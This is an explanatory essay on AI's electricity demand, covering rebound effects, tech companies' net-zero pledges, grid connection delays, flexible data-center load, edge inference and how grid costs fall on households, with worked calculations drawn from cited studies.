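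Lee and colleagues also describe an indirect effect, in which better processors lead operators to buy more memory, and a macroeconomic one, in which people find new uses for cheap computing, such as running large models for everyday conversation. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* adds that a reasoning model can always use more computation to reason for longer or search further. People's time limits how much text they can read, but an agent checking its own work has no obvious stopping point.

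Rising energy use does not by itself prove a rebound, because AI use would have grown anyway as models improved and companies put them into more products. If energy and cost per task halve while total energy use doubles, the number of tasks must have grown fourfold. If ε is 0.5, lower cost explains only a factor of 1.41, and the remaining factor of 2.83 comes from growth that would have happened anyway. Without the efficiency gain, total energy use would have risen to 2.83 times its original level instead of doubling.

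Some writers treat growth that accompanies efficiency gains as growth caused by them. Wu and colleagues say that Meta's optimizations reduced operating power by a net 28.5% over two years, rather than the 59% that four successive cuts of 20% would give (1 − 0.8⁴), because the company kept adding AI equipment. They call the continued rise in AI electricity demand an example of Jevons' paradox, but they do not show how much of the growth the savings caused. *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* has the same problem in its Google example. One generation of Google's AI chips was 2.7 times as energy efficient as the one before while the company's emissions rose, but that doesn't show that better chips caused the rise. Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025), in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, complain that much of the debate about AI has concentrated on direct impacts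 such as energy and water use. Strubell is one of Lee's co-authors on *Carbon Connect*.

If a rebound is large, more efficient engineering may not be enough. Wei Wang, a computer architect at ByteDance, argues in Computer Architecture Today for carbon prices and limits on energy use as well. Lee and colleagues similarly ask whether society computes too much because nobody pays for the damage done by carbon emissions.

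### The net-zero pledges

At the end of the 2024 podcast, Lee said the ways to make AI sustainable were "fairly clear": more renewable energy, storage, and sometimes waiting for renewable power to become available. The remaining decisions were which mix to use and how much to pay. In 2025, NPR reported his doubt about companies' net-zero goals, given their "current infrastructure investment plans." Google, Microsoft and Meta had pledged to reach net zero by 2030, and Amazon by 2040.

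The two statements are compatible because the first is about what engineers could do, with no deadline, and the second is about what companies were on course to do. *Carbon Connect*, which came out a few months before the podcast, already had discouraging numbers, so Lee had not suddenly become pessimistic. If computing's energy demand stayed at its 2020 level and US renewable capacity grew by 10% a year, emissions from computing's electricity would fall by 36%, short of the 45% cut that the International Telecommunication Union wants by 2030. If demand grew by 10–25% a year, computing would have to adopt renewable energy 1.7 to 1.9 times as fast as the US average to achieve the 45% cut. Someone who heard only the podcast could still have come away more hopeful than the paper warranted.

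Emissions have so far risen, as Lee feared. Webber (2026), in *Big tech was embracing clean energy and turning a corner*, compared tech companies' sustainability reports over roughly the first five years of their climate commitments. Emissions rose by nearly 50% at Google, 33% at Amazon, more than 23% at Microsoft and more than 60% at Meta. These figures cover each whole company, so AI did not cause all of the increase. Google now calls its 2030 goals a "moonshot," while Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, says he is confident Microsoft will meet its own.

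A company could reach net zero on paper while its data centers run partly on gas, because firms typically add up a year's electricity use and buy renewable energy or credits to match. Lee and colleagues point out that a "net-zero" data center can still draw carbon-intensive power for many hours, because the wind and solar farms it pays for produce electricity at other times or in other places. Jay Dietrich of the Uptime Institute, a data center research group, told Webber that the biggest operators can probably pay for all the clean power and offsets needed for carbon neutrality, although he expects many companies to extend their deadlines. If he is right that they can pay, Lee's prediction could fail under today's accounting rules. Proposed changes would make net zero harder to claim by requiring companies to buy clean power from the same region and for the same hours as their electricity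 use.

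## Engineering analysis of grid connection and flexible demand

A company that can pay for clean power still has to get it to its data center. According to NewsData's summary of its interview with Lee, a new data center takes 12 to 24 months to build, while power plants and transmission lines take years. A company can therefore finish a data center long before the grid can power it.

Knowledge at Wharton's article on Lee's workshop gives an average wait of more than five years for interconnection but does not define the figure. It follows a sentence about the need for more power generation, so it probably describes new power plants. Berkeley Lab, which tracks power plants' applications to join the grid, found that the typical plant completed in 2023 had taken about five years from its first request to commercial operation, including construction.

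Data centers apply separately from power plants, as customers of a local utility, and their wait depends on how much spare capacity nearby lines, substations and power plants have. In 2024 Dominion Energy, the main utility in northern Virginia, warned that the largest new sites could wait up to seven years. A site near an underused substation might connect far sooner, so the average wait for power plants is a poor predictor of a given data center's wait in 2026.

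Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Simon Guevara (2026) report in *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* that in 2021 utilities expected to add 24 GW of capacity over five years to meet growth in peak demand. By 2024 that figure had risen to 166 GW, about 90 GW of it for data centers.

### Lee's case for flexible load

Utilities build for the highest load of the year, so much of their equipment has spare capacity the rest of the time. If a data center could draw less power during the few hours of highest demand, a utility might be able to connect it before finishing every upgrade. Arthur van Benthem, who ran the workshop with Lee, suggested giving such data centers priority in permitting.

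Lee first argued for flexible load as a way to cut carbon emissions. On the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's podcast, he proposed computing more when sun or wind is plentiful and less at other times. After the workshop, he also spoke of computing less "to ensure grid stability." His plan requires batteries, jobs that can wait, and chips whose power use rises and falls with their workload.

Suppose a 100 MW data center has to cut its load for four hours and can postpone half its computing. If its servers draw half their full power when idle, its load falls only to 75 MW. With perfectly energy-proportional hardware, which draws power in proportion to the work it does, the load would fall to 50 MW. Processors already save some power through frequency scaling, which means running slower when there is less to do. Lee wants chip designers to widen the range over which power can vary, because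 a data center can't respond to the grid if its hardware draws nearly the same power at every level of work.

An operator can delay a training run or a batch of data preparation, but someone who asks a chatbot a question expects a prompt answer. Delayed work still has to be done later. Running a site at half speed for four hours leaves a backlog equal to two hours of work at full speed, and a data center that is always busy has no spare machines to clear it. The operator must then finish late or buy more hardware.

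Batteries could cover the work that cannot wait. Running the remaining 50 MW for four hours takes 200 MWh of storage, ignoring losses, compared with 400 MWh if the operator postpones nothing. Postponing work and using batteries help by changing when the site draws power from the grid. They do not reduce its total electricity use, and charging losses would raise it slightly.

### Whether expensive chips should wait

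Lee supports flexible load but, according to NewsData's summary, doubts that time-of-use rates will help much in the near future. The summary doesn't explain his doubt, but the cost of AI hardware may be a reason.

Suppose a GPU earns $2 an hour and draws 1 kilowatt, including its share of the cooling. If a time-of-use rate raises the price of electricity from 8 to 24 cents per kilowatt-hour at peak, switching the GPU off for an hour saves 24 cents but gives up $2, so the operator will keep computing.

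Rare cuts are easier to justify. PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in 13 states including Pennsylvania and Virginia, holds auctions to pay power plants for being available when demand peaks. *Do Data Centers Increase Or Decrease Your Electric Bill?*, a commentary on Substack, reports that the price hit a cap of $333 per megawatt per day in consecutive auctions. If a data center could avoid paying for 25 MW of that capacity, it would save:

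25 MW × $333 × 365 days ≈ $3.0 million a year

On the assumptions above, switching off 25 MW of GPUs gives up $50,000 of revenue an hour, so the arrangement pays if the cuts total less than about 60 hours a year. An earlier connection could be worth far more, since a 100 MW site would take in $4.8 million a day, more than a full year's saving on capacity. An operator might therefore ignore time-of-use rates but accept occasional cuts in return for a faster connection, so Lee's two positions are consistent.

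A trial in 2025 showed that software can make such cuts without stopping every job. Emerald AI, a software company, ran it on 256 GPUs in a commercial data center in Phoenix, Arizona. The GPUs handled a representative mix of AI jobs, each with a limit on how far the software could slow it. When the grid was near its peak, the software slowed or paused the jobs with looser limits and protected the rest. Power use fell by 25% for three hours while the jobs stayed within their limits, and the company added no batteries or special hardware.

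That is good evidence that the method works on a small cluster. But 256 GPUs draw a few hundred kilowatts at most, and Emerald AI sells the software it was testing. A customer that has rented a whole data center to finish one urgent training run may have very little work it is willing to slow down.

### Power swings in training

Training also causes unintended changes in a site's load. The GPUs draw more power while they calculate than while they exchange results. Because they all switch together, their swings add up. If 200,000 GPUs each drew 500 watts less during an exchange, the site's load would fall by 100 MW and then jump back.

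In *Electricity Demand and Grid Impacts of AI Data Centers*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) report that the power demand of large GPU clusters can swing by hundreds of megawatts within seconds. Power plants and grid equipment have trouble following changes that fast. Kann said on Latitude Media's *Catalyst* that the swings also cause problems for equipment inside the data center.

Kann described a crude remedy in which some operators give the GPUs dummy calculations during the exchanges to keep their power use level. This can waste a lot of electricity. If exchanges took up a tenth of the time, filling a 100 MW dip would waste 10 MW on average, or 87,600 MWh a year, enough to supply about 8,000 households.

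Lee said many people are considering batteries, which could absorb the swings without the dummy work. The batteries would need high power but very little storage, since covering 100 MW for ten seconds takes less than 0.3 MWh. He thought adjusting the software might still be the easiest solution, because engineers control it so precisely, and he called this an active area of research.

### Smaller data centers for inference

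A single machine can answer a chatbot request without waiting for the other machines in the building, so Lee sees little technical penalty in spreading inference over several smaller sites.

Kann asked Lee to imagine that the Dallas area needed 1,000 MW of inference and that developers had to choose between one 1,000 MW site and ten 100 MW sites. Lee agreed that finding power for the smaller sites may eventually become easier. Ten sites could use spare capacity at ten different substations. But the region's power plants would still have to supply all of them, so splitting the load does little for an area short of generation. PJM is such an area. According to the Substack commentary, it recently fell 6,623 MW short of its reliability target, the first shortfall in its history.

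Kann pressed Lee for a guess about 2035. Lee said 80% of inference could run locally, with the rest in large data centers. Most of the local share would be at edge sites, and perhaps 1% would be on phones and other personal devices. His estimate excluded training. If training took 40% of all AI computing, for example, local inference would be 48% of the total. At 100 MW each, the ten sites in Kann's Dallas example would be slightly too large to count as edge sites under his definition.

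Lee based the 80% on a common pattern in computer systems, in which a few popular tasks account for most of the use. Content delivery networks exploit this by keeping copies of popular web pages near readers. A stored page can serve many people, but a model usually has to compute each answer anew because the prompt and the earlier conversation differ. An operator can copy the model to an edge site, but that site needs enough GPUs to run it.

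The most popular tasks may also need the least computing per request. Suppose 80 of every 100 requests need one unit of computing each, while the other 20 need ten units each. The popular requests would then use 80 of 280 units, or 29% of the computing. Long reasoning and video generation could create such a gap between the share of requests and the share of computing, and Lee's guess was about computing rather than the number of requests.

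His expectation that software will generate most inference also counts against the guess. He told Kann that a search engine already running in a large data center in Nebraska could query a model in the same building. Moving the model closer to the user would then bring little benefit. Speed matters more for robots and autonomous vehicles, which have to react quickly to hazards. Lee said chatbot users have learned to wait several seconds for an answer. He thinks edge sites will become more attractive if AI companies start to compete on speed.

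Existing edge sites would need expensive changes too. Lee pointed out that their wiring and cooling may suit general-purpose processors, which use much less power than GPUs. According to Chen and colleagues, a traditional server rack draws 7–10 kilowatts and one of Nvidia's recent AI racks draws about 120. A room with enough power for 100 traditional racks at 10 kilowatts each could run only eight of the Nvidia racks, and air cooling would not be enough for them.

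Lee's low figure for personal devices is easier to defend. He compared a data center model with a trillion parameters to a phone model with 7 billion. At one byte per parameter, the first needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory and the second needs 7. Phones also have small batteries and get hot. The case for 80% is much weaker, because it depends on which uses of AI become popular and on whether anyone will pay for faster answers.

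Lee agreed with Kann that moving inference to smaller sites could raise total energy use, because large operators run their buildings more efficiently. Dion Harris of Nvidia had suggested the opposite on the Kleinman Center's podcast, where he said smaller edge workloads could run "in a much more efficient way." The possible penalty is easy to calculate from PUE, using 1.4 as an illustrative value for smaller sites:

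| Where 1,000 MW of computers run | Calculation | Power from the grid |
|---|---|---|
| All in large sites, PUE 1.1 | 1,000 × 1.1 | 1,100 MW |
| All in smaller sites, PUE 1.4 | 1,000 × 1.4 | 1,400 MW |
| 80% in smaller sites | 200 × 1.1 + 800 × 1.4 | 1,340 MW |

Lee's 80% would therefore raise power use by about 22% in this example. Developers would also need either ten smaller sites with connections of 140 MW each or fourteen sites of 100 MW. The increase could be smaller in new buildings. Chen and colleagues give PUE ranges of 1.1–1.3 for liquid cooling piped directly to the chips and 1.1–2.9 for air cooling, so the increase would be largest if companies reused old air-cooled buildings.

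### Who pays for new equipment

Participants in Lee's workshop worried that households would pay for the power lines and plants that data centers need. That can happen, but a new data center can also lower other customers' bills. Rivera Rivota and colleagues, whose paper Google.org supported, explain that regulators let a utility recover its operating expenses and earn a return on its equipment, then divide the total among its customers.

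A hypothetical utility that has to collect $1 billion a year and sells 10 million MWh charges an average of $100 per MWh. A data center then adds 1 million MWh of sales. If serving it costs an extra $50 million and everyone pays the same rate, the average falls to about $95. If it costs an extra $200 million, the average rises to about $109. But if the data center pays the whole $200 million, everyone else still pays an average of $100.

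The Brattle Group, a consultancy, found a similar spread in a November 2026 report. According to the summary in *The truth about data centers and electricity prices* (Roberts, 2026), a large new customer can cut other customers' rates by as much as 6% or raise them by as much as 9%. Regulators control most of the factors behind this difference. For example, they can require a data center to pay a minimum bill even if it uses less electricity than planned, or ask it to bring its own power supply.

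Vishrut Rana, Christian Kaps and Serguei Netessine, of Harvard and Penn, studied 385 data centers and 42 utilities that serve them, according to Nordqvist (2026) in *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices*. They compared actual prices with an estimate of what prices would have been without the data centers added from 2020 to 2025. Those additions raised residential prices by $1.70 per MWh and industrial prices by $5.40, or about 4% and 15% of the total increases over the period. A household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month would pay an extra $1.70 each month.

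Rana and colleagues found no discernible increase in electricity prices from the big technology companies' own data centers, but did find one from colocation centers, which rent space to other businesses. Contracts could explain part of that difference. The average also hides local effects. Slashdot's *Do Data Centers Have a Smaller Effect on Electricity Prices* (2026) quotes The Washington Post as saying that data centers have pushed some costs onto households in the area PJM covers. Netessine, one of the researchers, was an Amazon Scholar until April 2026, although the team took no funding from the companies they discuss.

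Other studies' answers differ partly because they measure different things. EPRI's *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026) estimates that doubling data center capacity lowered residential prices by 3.5% for a fixed level of demand. In *Processing Power*, Kay, Reaser and Taylor (2026) calculate that data centers had raised wholesale prices by 6.9% nationally by 2025, but wholesale power is only part of a household's bill.

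Bot Mutiny's *Cornell Study* (2026) reports that Cornell researchers estimate data centers paid 38% of the $8.25 billion in new grid infrastructure costs tied to their growth in 2025, and that most of the remaining $5.13 billion fell on residents. The average effect on prices could still be small, because billions of dollars spread over tens of millions of households add only a little to each bill. But CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* (2026) reports that lower-income rural households carry a disproportionate share.
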